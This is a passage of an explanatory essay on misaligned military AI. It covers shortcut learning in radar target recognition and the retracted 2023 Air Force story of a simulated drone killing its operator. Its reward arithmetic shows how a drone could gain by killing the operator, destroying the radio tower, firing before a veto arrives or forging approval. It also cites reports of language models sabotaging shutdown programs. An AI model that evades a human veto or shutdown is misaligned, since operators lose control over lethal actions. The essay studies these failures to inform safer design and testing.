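In familiar scenes, the network given only images with the vehicle blanked out still scored 63.3%, about 25 times what guessing would give. Vehicles in this collection are not always in the middle, so Shaya checked whether the position of the blanked square revealed the answer. A network given only the outline of the mask scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%.

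The 63.3% would probably be lower under a stricter test. The collection's official split assigns images to training and testing at random, and Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A network could therefore recognise the particular patch of ground where a truck stood. The held-back photographs in the tank legend had the same weakness.

In new scenes, accuracy on whole images fell to 22.8%, but it rose to 30.8% when the network saw only the square around each vehicle. This improvement is good evidence that the distant ground had been misleading the network. Shaya found the same gain separately in the factory, urban and woodland images.

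But the distant ground explains only a small part of the drop. Accuracy on whole images was 96.8% in the training scenes and fell by 74 points in new ones. With only the central square, it fell by about 64 points, from 94.7% to 30.8%. The square also contains a lot of ground, since the box around a typical vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the area of an 80-by-80 square. A tighter crop might recover more accuracy, or the vehicles themselves might look too different in radar images taken in new surroundings.

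Under the three-question test, this is a mixture of two failures. The network had learned a shortcut to the extent that it chose its labels from the ground, and a weapon that steered by those labels would have a misaligned objective. There was also a capability failure to the extent that the network could no longer recognise a truck even without misleading ground around it. Researchers could separate the two by pasting each vehicle onto ground that had accompanied a different type in training. If the label followed the ground, the network would be competently recognising the ground instead of the vehicle. Geng and colleagues swapped the ground in MSTAR's test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, which suggests that their networks were using both the vehicle and the ground.

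Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint. His MSTAR result agrees with earlier studies, but his results with ATRNet-STAR's vehicles blanked out have yet to be independently replicated. However, his full-image score in new scenes falls within the 12.9% to 33.6% range that ATRNet-STAR's creators reported for comparable networks.

### Whether modern methods prevent the shortcut

Branwen doubts that a modern network trained by standard methods would make the mistake in the legend. Engineers routinely standardise the brightness of images and train on shifted, flipped and recoloured copies. They also tend to start with a network already trained on a million varied photographs, which should make it rely on edges and shapes instead of average brightness. If these measures failed, any competent engineer would see the problem in a map of the pixels that influenced the network's answer.

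Shaya used most of these measures. He stretched the contrast of every image to a common range, shifted and flipped the training images, and started with a network already trained on photographs. The network still learned the shortcut because none of these steps removes the texture of the ground. Branwen's narrower claim about average brightness could still be right, but that matters little if the network can use texture instead.

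Prior training helps somewhat. Li and colleagues found that a network called ConvNeXt-Tiny relied less on the ground when it had first been trained on photographs, and its test accuracy rose from 55% to 98%. Even so, the ground's share for this network was 50%.

Prior training on radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya repeated his tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. In the two standard tests, it scored almost the same as the other network on whole images but 4 to 6 points higher when shown only the ground. In new scenes it scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% when shown only the central square. Shaya suspects that the earlier training made SARATR-X good at modelling terrain, but he has not tested this.

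Heiligers and Huizing found the shortcut using the kind of map that Branwen recommends. But somebody had to make the map, and nothing in the usual accuracy score suggested a need for one.

The MSTAR results show that a network can classify tanks and trucks very well by the usual measure while depending heavily on where the vehicles were parked. These results come from research collections, and they don't show that any radar-guided weapon in service relies on the ground. The makers of such a weapon may have more varied images or check for the problem.

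### The Air Force test of 2021

People sometimes mention a US Air Force test alongside these cases, but its cause appears to have been different. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, included in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* of 13 December 2021, reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles.

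Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not a score from an earlier test. Simpson said this overconfidence worried him more than the low accuracy, and he blamed the people who supplied the wrong training data.

His account gives no evidence that the program used a shortcut, and nobody reported that it was finding roads, shadows or a type of soil instead of missiles. The simplest explanation is that the program had not learned what a missile looks like from above, which would make this a capability failure caused by a distribution shift. But the change in angle may not be the cause, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed at the same time.

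Shaya's experiments show that a change of viewing angle can reduce accuracy this much. He trained networks on ATRNet-STAR at some angles and tested them at others, always with 230 images of each type of vehicle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The sensors and tasks differed from the Air Force's, so the similarity between the last figure and the Air Force's 25% is a coincidence. With the number of images fixed, training at more angles didn't help. Networks tested 15 degrees from the nearest training angle averaged 57.9% after training at one angle and 56.3% after training at three.

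A viewing angle can also become a shortcut. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 types of vehicle at both 15 and 60 degrees, and images of the other ten types only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, it recognised 9.0% of vehicles from those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The network had apparently learned that an image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle, and it assigned 89.5% of vehicles from the other ten types to one of those 30.

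An army could easily create this problem. Its satellites and drones search for enemy missile launchers, so it might have images of them taken from steep angles but only roadside photographs of civilian fuel tankers. A network trained on both could learn to treat the steep angle as evidence of a launcher. A tanker seen from above would then be in more danger than if the army had collected no steep images.

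Simpson's test might have involved something similar, but he described a program looking for one kind of target, and there is no breakdown of its mistakes. To find out, the Air Force would have needed to show the program images of empty ground and of other objects, taken from a steep angle.

Whatever the cause of the high confidence, most mistakes by a program like Simpson's would pass a strict score threshold. This limits how much safer an engineer could make a weapon using such a program by letting it attack only when its score is high.

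### The dispute over retelling the legend

Many people who doubt the tank story tell it anyway. Fraser wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this did not matter, because it was "a perfect illustration of the biggest problem behind neural networks". The problem he meant was that people cannot work out what a large trained network is doing. Yudkowsky introduced the story as a parable that might or might not be fact. The case for telling it is that it is short, needs no mathematics and correctly describes a real type of failure.

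Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story. People cannot learn from a legend how common the problem is or how much it reduces accuracy, and engineers who build tools to detect it need real networks to test them on. He also thinks the story makes people complacent, because it makes neural networks sound like toys that fail outside the laboratory and suggests that their failures are funny and easy to spot once somebody compares the photographs.

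He also objects that the story draws attention to the wrong danger. He considers biased training data a fairly minor problem that tends to correct itself, because a system in use keeps producing new examples of its own mistakes. A wrong reward worries him more, because no amount of extra data fixes it and a better learner exploits it more thoroughly.

Branwen is right about the reward, but the rest of his argument applies poorly to weapons. An attack drone destroys itself on arrival, and its owners may never learn what it hit, so the mistake may not produce a new training example. As evidence of severity, Branwen cites a 2011 study in which a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another, which he considers a moderate loss. The more recent fall from 96.8% to 22.8% on ATRNet-STAR is much larger, although only part of it comes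 from the background.

Real cases are also harder to resolve than the one in the legend, where the problem ends once someone notices the weather. Researchers have published warnings about MSTAR's background since 2004, but others still report 99% accuracy on the dataset as evidence of progress.

True stories can also turn into legends. Many people have heard of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose in 2016 to see whether people would notice, but later writers presented the flaw as an accident. Branwen's own list of real cases begins with a poorly evidenced story that Soviet anti-tank dogs learned to follow the smell of diesel.

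A better example on the list is a mistake that the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described from his own work. His project photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol. His student assistants photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the influential pixels showed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, even when there is no obvious reason to. The same precaution would apply to an army photographing tanks.

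## The 2023 story of the drone that killed its operator, and whether it could happen

In the best-known story about a misaligned weapon, a drone kills its operator for ordering it to hold fire. A US Air Force colonel told the story in May 2023 as something that had happened in a simulation. In early June he took this back and said the Air Force had never run such a test, so the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way. But the mechanism it describes is clear enough to check with arithmetic, and whether a drone would kill its operator depends heavily on details the colonel left out.

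### What Hamilton said and how he corrected it

The colonel was Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He was not opposed to automation, and had worked on the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which pilots resisted because it took over the controls. He spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's combat air summit in London on 23–24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Robinson and Bridgewater's report for the Society, covered his talk in a few paragraphs under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

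In the story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final "go/no go". The operator sometimes told the drone to spare a site that it had correctly identified. But the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

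The story spread widely at the start of June, within days of public warnings from technology executives that AI could wipe out humanity. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the story might have interested only a few specialists (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled*, 2023).

On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. In Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), she called the story a hypothetical thought experiment and said that Hamilton's comments were likely "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". The Society published a correction the same day. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke", that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that the Air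 Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". But The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* quotes him as adding that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible.

Stefanek blamed the people who repeated Hamilton's words, while Hamilton said he had misspoken. Hamilton's explanation fits the record better. Robinson and Bridgewater quote him as saying "We were training it in simulation" and later "We trained the system". More context could make those sentences hypothetical only if he had told the audience beforehand that he was making the case up, and his correction does not claim that he did. Still, "misspoke" is too mild a word for several consecutive sentences in the past tense. He may have presented an invented case as real to make it vivid, or heard it from someone else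 and believed it. The public record does not show which.

It is also possible that the test took place and both denials are false. The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure, entirely virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded a test group. This is a reasonable objection to Stefanek's denial but a weaker one to Hamilton's, because he would have known about such a test, although he also had an employer to protect. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) acknowledges that outsiders cannot verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners have run, but finds no evidence that the incident happened as Hamilton first described it. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) also reported the retraction, in response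 to an Instagram video claiming that the drone "had a mind of its own".

The denials are fairly narrow, covering only simulations like the one in the story. They leave open whether an Air Force AI agent has ever exploited its reward in a less dramatic way. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, also noted that Hamilton's correction did not rule the scenario out.

### Where the thought experiment came from

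Nobody has publicly identified the thought experiment's author. Full Fact found no details about where outside the military it came from. When DefenseScoop asked for more information and an interview with Hamilton, an Air Force spokesperson replied only that the service had quickly clarified his statement.

The idea was several years old. "The Off-Switch Game" and "Safely Interruptible Agents", both from 2016, analysed why an agent that earns reward for a task might resist people who can stop it. In 2017, Robert Miles presented a popular version on the YouTube channel Computerphile, about a tea-making robot that fights off a person reaching for its stop button. Miles also went through a series of fixes, each of which created a new problem, much as the operator penalty does in Hamilton's story. The resemblance does not establish where Hamilton got the idea.

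Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast, interviewed Hamilton some time after July 2023. According to the museum's summary of the interview, a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, and AI is software and mathematics following narrow rules that humans set. This view is compatible with his calling the drone's behaviour plausible, although it sounds like a retreat. A drone that killed its operator to raise a score would also be following mathematics that humans had set, though badly.

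In *At Altitude* (January 2024), Eddins interviewed Hamilton for the Air Force's own magazine. In the written introduction, Eddins attributed preconceptions about military AI partly to media portrayals of violent machines, but did not mention the drone. In *Will AI replace fighter pilots*, Davies spoke to Hamilton after he had left the Air Force. The episode has a segment of about eight minutes titled "Thought Exercise Presentation", which may be the drone story, followed by a discussion of how to make sure an AI drone does not hit a bus.

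### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose a drone that never misses trains in a simulator against ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator vetoes 30% of the attacks, and the drone earns nothing for those sites. Killing the operator ends the vetoes but uses up time in which the drone could have earned 10 points.

A drone that obeys earns 70 points on average. A drone that kills the operator first destroys all ten sites and earns 100 − 10 = 90. More generally, let there be N targets worth v points each, a veto rate of p and an attack cost of c. Obeying earns Nv(1 − p) and attacking earns Nv − c, so attacking pays when

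Nvp > c.

Here the left-hand side is 30 and the right-hand side is 10. The attack also destroys something the designers value far more than 20 points, so this is specification gaming, and the reward is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

With these numbers, the inequality implies that the attack lowers the drone's expected score if the operator vetoes fewer than one shot in ten. The incentive to attack is therefore strongest when the operator intervenes often, which is presumably when the drone most needs an operator. Once the operator is dead, each remaining site is worth an extra 3 points on average, so the attack raises the expected score only while at least four sites are left.

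Suppose the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator. That option then scores 40, below the 70 for obeying. Any penalty above 20 would have been enough. But destroying the radio tower also ends the vetoes, and if the drone loses only 5 points for the time this takes, that option scores 95.

| Policy | Original reward | After the 50-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every veto | 70 | 70 |
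| Kill the operator | 90 | 40 |
| Destroy the radio tower | 95 | 95 |

Destroying the tower was the best option from the start. If the drone had found both attacks during training, it would have learned to attack the tower, and nobody would have needed to add a penalty for killing the operator. Hamilton's order of events makes sense if destroying the tower loses more points than killing the operator did before the penalty, but fewer than the 30 lost to vetoes. If it loses 15 points, for example, attacking the tower earns 85, so the drone would learn to do it only after the penalty was added. Alternatively, the drone might not have found the tower attack at first.

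The designers could add a penalty for destroying the tower too, but the drone could then fly behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach. A better fix is to award no points for destroying sites the operator would veto, whether or not the order gets through. The designers can do this in a simulator because they also write the simulated operator, so they know which sites it would veto. Killing the operator then scores 70 − 10 = 60, which is less than the score for obeying. Any other way of cutting the link that takes time also scores less than obeying. This fix would be harder on a real test range, where nobody may know what order a silenced operator would have given.

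Another possible repair is to give the drone 10 points for obeying a veto, so that it could obey and still earn the full 100. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, developed a general form of this idea, called utility indifference, in which a compensating reward makes an agent neutral about whether people intervene. The compensation has to be exact, which is difficult when actions take different amounts of time. If the drone can collect a veto in half the time it takes to destroy a missile site, it can score faster by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, such as school buses.

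### What else would have to be true

The arithmetic only compares scores. A trained drone would act on the difference only if several other conditions held, and the experts who spoke to DefenseScoop doubted that they did. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the event could have happened as Hamilton described it. Scharre said that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do surprising things, but more often because they take directions literally or find hacks in their reward than because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controller, which is rare. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell so that it never lost.

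Scharre is right about the psychology, and Hamilton's phrase "started realising" is misleading. But training strengthens whatever behaviour comes before a high score, so a drone would not have to know what an operator is in order to kill one, just as the Tetris program did not have to understand losing in order to avoid it.

The simulator is a more serious obstacle, because its designers would have had to place the operator at a location inside the simulated world, let the drone's weapons reach that location, and program the vetoes to stop when the operator died. They would have had no obvious reason to do this. The easiest way to simulate a veto is with a line of code that blocks 30% of attacks at random, which leaves no operator for the drone to attack. The policy would also have to be able to aim at things other than missile sites, and many designers would prevent that by giving it a list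 of sites to choose from.

The attack must then occur by chance during training. Suppose a stray missile kills the operator in one episode in 10,000. A million episodes would give about 100 examples, which may be enough for the system to learn the pattern. If the accident happened only once in ten million episodes, the chance of it occurring at all in a million episodes would be about 10%.

Even 100 examples would not stand out much, because vetoes are random in this model. An obedient drone receives at most one veto, and so scores 90 or more, in about 15% of episodes. The training program has to link a high score after an attack to the attack rather than to chance. Once it has made attacks slightly more common, however, it gets many more examples to learn from, and the behaviour could then spread quickly.

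An untrained drone fires almost at random, so it hits the operator by accident more often than a skilled one does. But it also misses most of the missile sites, which means it loses few points to the vetoes. A drone that hits one site in five earns 14 points by obeying and 10 by killing the operator. With these numbers, killing the operator earns more only once the drone hits more than a third of the sites it fires at. By then training has usually made its behaviour less varied, so such accidents are rarer. They are most common while killing the operator still lowers the drone's score, and training then discourages it.

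The drone would not have needed to rewrite its own parameters during the test, although The War Zone asked whether it would. The training program changes the weights between episodes, and a finished policy can carry out the attack with its weights fixed. The War Zone also asked why the designers would only deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when they could block it entirely, for example by marking an area the drone could not fire into. This objection is better, because a hand-written rule against firing near the operator would stop the attack even though the reward still favoured it, but the designers would have to remember to protect the tower as well.

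Finally, the behaviour would have to carry over to the real world. The crew of a large military drone may sit thousands of miles away, out of range of its weapons. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine is often within a few miles of the front, but the drone would still have to use its camera to find the pilot in a trench or a cellar. A policy that had learned to fire at a marker in a simulator would probably fail at this.

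An agent built on a language model could avoid much of the difficulty of discovering a way around its operator. It might read in its instructions that the operator can cancel attacks, and work out how to prevent this without ever having tried it. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several language models behaved similarly on ordinary computers. They sometimes sabotaged a shutdown program so that they could finish a series of simple tasks, even when instructed not to interfere with it. How often this happened depended a lot on the wording of the instructions, and no weapon was involved. The finding still makes it harder to argue that a system could discover such an exploit only by accident.

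### Outrunning the veto

A reward-trained drone can get around a veto without attacking the operator or the communications link, by firing before the order arrives. Suppose the order takes four seconds to arrive and the drone can fire after two. If hurrying makes it miss one site in ten, it still earns 90 points, the same as it would by killing the operator.

A drone could learn to fire before the veto arrives even if the simulator included only a realistic delay and no operator who could be killed. It would learn this easily, because the timing of its shots would vary during training and slightly earlier shots would earn slightly more reward. The designers might not notice, since prompt firing looks like good performance in a playback, while an attack on the drone's own side would be obvious. If they saw vetoes repeatedly arriving just after launch, they might assume the radio was at fault.

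Hurrying the operator is therefore a much more likely form of Hamilton's scenario than killing the operator. It could also do harm. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute to decide. Nobody had trained Patriot to rush its crew, but a learned system could learn to do so if speed raised its score.

### When every shot needs approval

Hamilton's account does not make clear what the drone did when it received no instruction. If the human gave the final "go", the drone should not have been able to fire without it. But killing the operator would help the drone only if it could fire without instruction.

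A weapon with a veto design attacks unless somebody stops it, while one with an approval design attacks only after somebody approves. If every shot in the model needs approval, a drone that kills its operator never receives another approval. It destroys no sites and loses 10 points for time, so it scores −10 instead of 70. Destroying the tower is just as useless. The reward now favors protecting both the operator and the tower, since the drone cannot score without them.

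The approval requirement works only if a hand-written program or a physical circuit between the policy and the missile blocks the launch until a valid approval arrives. Suppose the designers instead only deducted 5 points for each unapproved shot. Destroying a site that the operator refused would still earn 5 points, so a drone that ignored the operator completely would earn 70 + 15 = 85 without needing to kill anyone. If the program or circuit failed to block a launch, the cause would be a malfunction or a design error in that barrier, even if the policy had learned the wrong objective.

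Requiring the operator's approval still leaves some gaps. A drone that could send messages on the operator's channel might learn to forge approval. A drone that chose which pictures to show the operator could learn to pick the ones most likely to win approval, such as a photo of a truck taken from an angle that makes a ladder look like a launcher. Commanders might also approve all ten sites before take-off and keep the right to cancel, which would bring back the veto design and its incentive to cut the link.

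The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already separates these designs, in different terms. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. The 2012 version of the directive also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not pick new targets by itself if it lost communications. A drone that followed that rule would gain nothing from destroying its own communications tower.

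Armies have a practical reason to weaken the rule. An enemy who jams the radio can disarm every drone that needs approval for each shot, which is partly why Ukrainian drones use target locks. The War Zone argued that swarms can be more effective the more autonomy they have, so commanders may come to see the operator as a hindrance. Requiring approval therefore removes the incentive in Hamilton's story but makes drones less effective, especially under jamming, and some armies will not want to accept that.

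### The off-switch game

Approval works by blocking the drone's actions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether a robot could instead have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Their robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. It tries to maximise U, the action's value to the human, but is unsure what U is.

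If the human knows U and chooses sensibly, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. Acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. It is always true that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

so the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

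The result changes if the drone facing the same ten missile sites is built to maximise what the operator wants. Each site has a 70% chance of being a good target, worth 10, and a 30% chance of being one the operator would refuse, worth −10. Shooting without asking is worth 7 − 3 = 4 per site, or 40 in total. Waiting for the operator is worth 7 per site, or 70 in total. Killing the operator first would leave the drone with 30. The vetoes add 30 points here, instead of removing 30 as in Hamilton's story, because each one prevents a strike that would score −10.

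The result depends on the operator being reliable. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e per site, which beats shooting only if e is below 0.3. The result also depends on the target remaining uncertain. Suppose the drone's sensor data give a 99% probability that a site is a good target, and the operator is wrong 5% of the time. Shooting is then worth more than waiting, 9.8 compared with 9.4.

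That might be the right decision if the confidence were justified. But image recognisers can be confident and wrong, as the Air Force's experimental missile-finding program was. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) also shows that mistakes in how programmers describe the possible rewards can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The approach in the off-switch game therefore requires programmers to specify the right uncertainty about the reward, instead of the right reward.

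It is also quite different from existing weapons. A policy like those that flew the X-62A learns from a fixed reward and has no explicit estimate of what its operator wants, so engineers could not make it defer as the robot does by changing a setting.

### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau, of DeepMind, and Armstrong took a different approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns, so that it would not learn to avoid or seek them. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot and carries it indoors. Because of these interruptions, the robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

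Whether this happens depends on how the agent estimates the value of its actions. Many methods keep a number Q(s, a) for how much reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. After an action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A method called Sarsa moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. If a person has just overridden the agent, Sarsa uses the overridden action, so the interruption lowers the estimate. Q-learning uses the best available action and ignores the override. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not, although a small change to Sarsa repairs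 it.

In the drone model, Sarsa would learn that leaving the operator alone earns 70 points and killing the operator earns 90. If each veto works by overriding the drone's action, Q-learning would value every site as though the drone could destroy it. It would then value leaving the operator alone at 100 points (ignoring the slight discounting) and killing the operator at 90. The drone would have no incentive to kill the operator, although neither the reward nor the operator has changed.

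One condition is that interruptions must sometimes fail during training, because the agent cannot learn the value of an action that is always blocked. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a range with live missiles. The veto must also replace the drone's action. If the simulator instead represents it as a radio message that cancels the points for a site, Q-learning treats the message like any other feature of the world, and the attack again earns the drone more points. The proof for Q-learning covers only agents that can keep a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, so it guarantees nothing about a large neural network.

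A safely interruptible drone learns nothing from its operator's vetoes. The operator could veto a thousand attacks on missile sites next to hospitals, and the drone would still try to attack the next one. The operator therefore has to catch every bad shot, and if the radio fails, nothing the drone has learned will stop it from firing. A drone like the robot in the off-switch game would instead treat the vetoes as information about what the operator wants.

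### What a thought experiment can establish

Hamilton's defenders disagreed about how his story was useful. Scharre called it a good thought experiment because the military should try to anticipate surprising behaviour. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop that the story should increase confidence in the department, since it showed people thinking through safety problems before even running a simulation. Shanahan thought the Pentagon's review process would have caught anything like what Hamilton described.

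The fact that someone thought of the problem is only a small reason for confidence. Hamilton said that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and he told it at a conference, so it doesn't show that the people who write rewards for Air Force drones had checked them for the same mistake. Shanahan may be right about the review, but he was predicting what it would find, and it would be harder to catch a drone that exploits its reward by firing two seconds early than one that kills its operator.

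A thought experiment can establish that an incentive exists under stated assumptions. Given ten sites, a 30% veto rate and a reward that gives points for destroying refused targets, killing the operator scores higher than obeying, 90 to 70. Nobody has to build a drone to confirm this. The same reasoning can refute a general claim, such as the claim that a large enough penalty for killing the operator will keep the operator in control. The radio tower is a sufficient counterexample to that claim, even if no such tower exists.

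The thought experiment cannot establish how often trained systems would act on the incentive to attack the operator. That depends on what the simulator contains and how the training method explores, and a story can omit both without anyone noticing. Hamilton was therefore only partly right that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The reward favors the attack in principle, but whether training would find it has to be tested. Shanahan's view that the attack could not have happened has the same weakness, because it also depends on a simulator that nobody has described.

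Researchers could collect the missing evidence without much difficulty. They could put a destructible operator in a simple simulator, set the veto rate at 5%, 15% or 30%, and train a hundred policies at each setting. They would need that many because repeated runs can differ. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that a machine-learning algorithm given the same task twice may produce two completely different outcomes. If the incentive mattered most, attacks would be rare at 5% and common at 15%, since attacking the operator starts to increase the expected reward at a 10% veto rate. If the main obstacle were discovering the attack, attacks would be rare at every setting until the researchers made accidental hits on the operator more frequent.

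## What testing can and cannot reveal

Suppose researchers ran that experiment at a 30% veto rate and none of the hundred policies attacked the operator. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such training runs produce the attack, but only in that simulator and with that training method. The 3% comes from the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb that a system with no failures in n independent trials probably has a failure rate below 3/n.

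If a weapon's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a weapon completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

Repeated trials work well for finding malfunctions. A rudder that jams once in 200 launches should jam about 15 times in 3,000 trials, largely regardless of what is on the road below. But whether a trial can reveal a misaligned objective depends on the scene. If the right goal and the wrong one call for the same action in every test scene, the problem will not show up, however many trials are run.

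The failure rate in use is (1 − s)p + sq, where s is the share of situations of a kind missing from the tests, p is the failure rate in tested kinds, and q is the failure rate in the missing kind. The tests put an upper limit only on p. Suppose aid convoys make up 2% of the vehicle groups a drone meets, but none appeared in its 3,000 trials, and the drone wrongly follows every one. Its failure rate could then be 2.1%, about 20 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish.

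Drawing the trials at random from real operations would help, but they could still miss rare situations. A situation that comes up in one of every 3,000 operations has a 37% chance of never appearing in 3,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent, and video frames usually aren't. If 3,000 frames come from ten flights, each over one road in one kind of weather, the number of independent trials may be closer to ten. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

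### Two rules with the same perfect score

Suppose testers have 1,000 images, half showing a truck on a dirt road and half showing an empty field. One network has learned to look for vehicles and another to look for dirt roads. Both score 100%, and the rule of three puts both error rates below 0.3%. The testers then add 100 images in which the two cues conflict.

| Test images | Correct with the vehicle rule | Correct with the terrain rule |
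|---|---|---|
| 500 trucks on dirt roads | 500 | 500 |
| 500 empty fields | 500 | 500 |
| 50 trucks in fields | 50 | 0 |
| 50 empty dirt roads | 50 | 0 |

A single conflicting image would be enough to separate these two rules, but testers need more because real networks often use several cues at once. Suppose a third network gets 70 of the 100 images right, 48 of them trucks in fields and only 22 of them empty roads. The breakdown shows, as the total does not, that this network can recognise a truck almost anywhere but also reports trucks on more than half of the empty roads.

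Testers should also report the conflicting images separately. On all 1,100 images together, the terrain rule scores 91%, which a buyer might accept.

### Changing the scene

Conflicting images, which separate a cue from the target, are the most direct test for a wrong goal or a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues did the same in CoinRun when they moved the coin. But the scenes can be hard to produce. Testing five vehicles on four kinds of ground in three kinds of weather takes 60 set-ups, and an army may not have a working example of the enemy vehicle it wants to film.

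Testers can reduce the number of scenes they use. Suppose they list ten features, such as a truck or a road, each either present or absent. There are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values, such as "truck present, road absent", at least once. This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods that the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) suggests for operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

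The main weakness is that people have to think of a cue before they can test for it. If a test crew had put an orange marker panel on every truck and nobody had listed panels as a feature, every truck in all six scenes would have one, and a network that had learned to find orange panels instead of trucks would pass.

Collecting test images in new places, with a different crew, can break links that nobody listed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) recommends collecting verification data separately from training data where possible. A large drop in accuracy on such images would show that something was wrong, but not which cue was responsible. A cue present in both crews' images, such as the panel, would still go unnoticed.

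Scene-changing tests also lose value once developers know about them. If developers add trucks in fields and empty roads to the training images, passing the test later shows only that the network no longer depends on roads. It may now depend on the next easiest cue. The Department of Defense manual partly addresses this by requiring an independent set of test data that testers don't share with developers.

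### Masking and editing the input

Testers can also mask part of an image and see whether the network's output changes. Researchers used this method to find that networks could use the surrounding ground to identify vehicles in radar images. Masking needs no new photographs and can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. If covering the roof of a truck makes the network stop detecting a truck, someone will probably look at the roof and see the orange panel.

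The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends checks of this kind because a model can do well on a small number of test cases by chance. Testers therefore need evidence that the model is making decisions "for the right reasons". They can remove an input and retrain the model, replace the input with random values, or measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. Some methods require a lot of computation. For example, calculating Shapley values by retraining the model on every combination of 20 inputs would take more than a million training runs, so engineers normally estimate them.

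The guidebook also describes metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. Testers change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If they replace the grass under a truck with sand, the label should stay the same, and if they remove the truck, the label should disappear. For a policy, they could rotate a whole simulated air battle by 90 degrees. If wind and sun play no part in the simulation, the aircraft's path should rotate with it but not otherwise change.

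Masking works poorly for a cue spread over the whole image. A network that had learned the weather, as in the tank legend, might give the same answer whichever patch the testers covered, because the rest of the picture would be just as bright. Testers could expose this by changing the brightness of the whole image, but only if they thought to try it. A coarse mask can also mislead them. If they cover the entire truck, they will find that the network relies on the truck but may never learn that it relies on the panel.

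### Scoring the outcome separately from the reward

Testers need a different test for specification gaming, because the policy may do very well on the measure its designers chose. For the missile battery that defends a power station, they could ignore the reward for intercepts and count hits on the station, which rose along with the reward.

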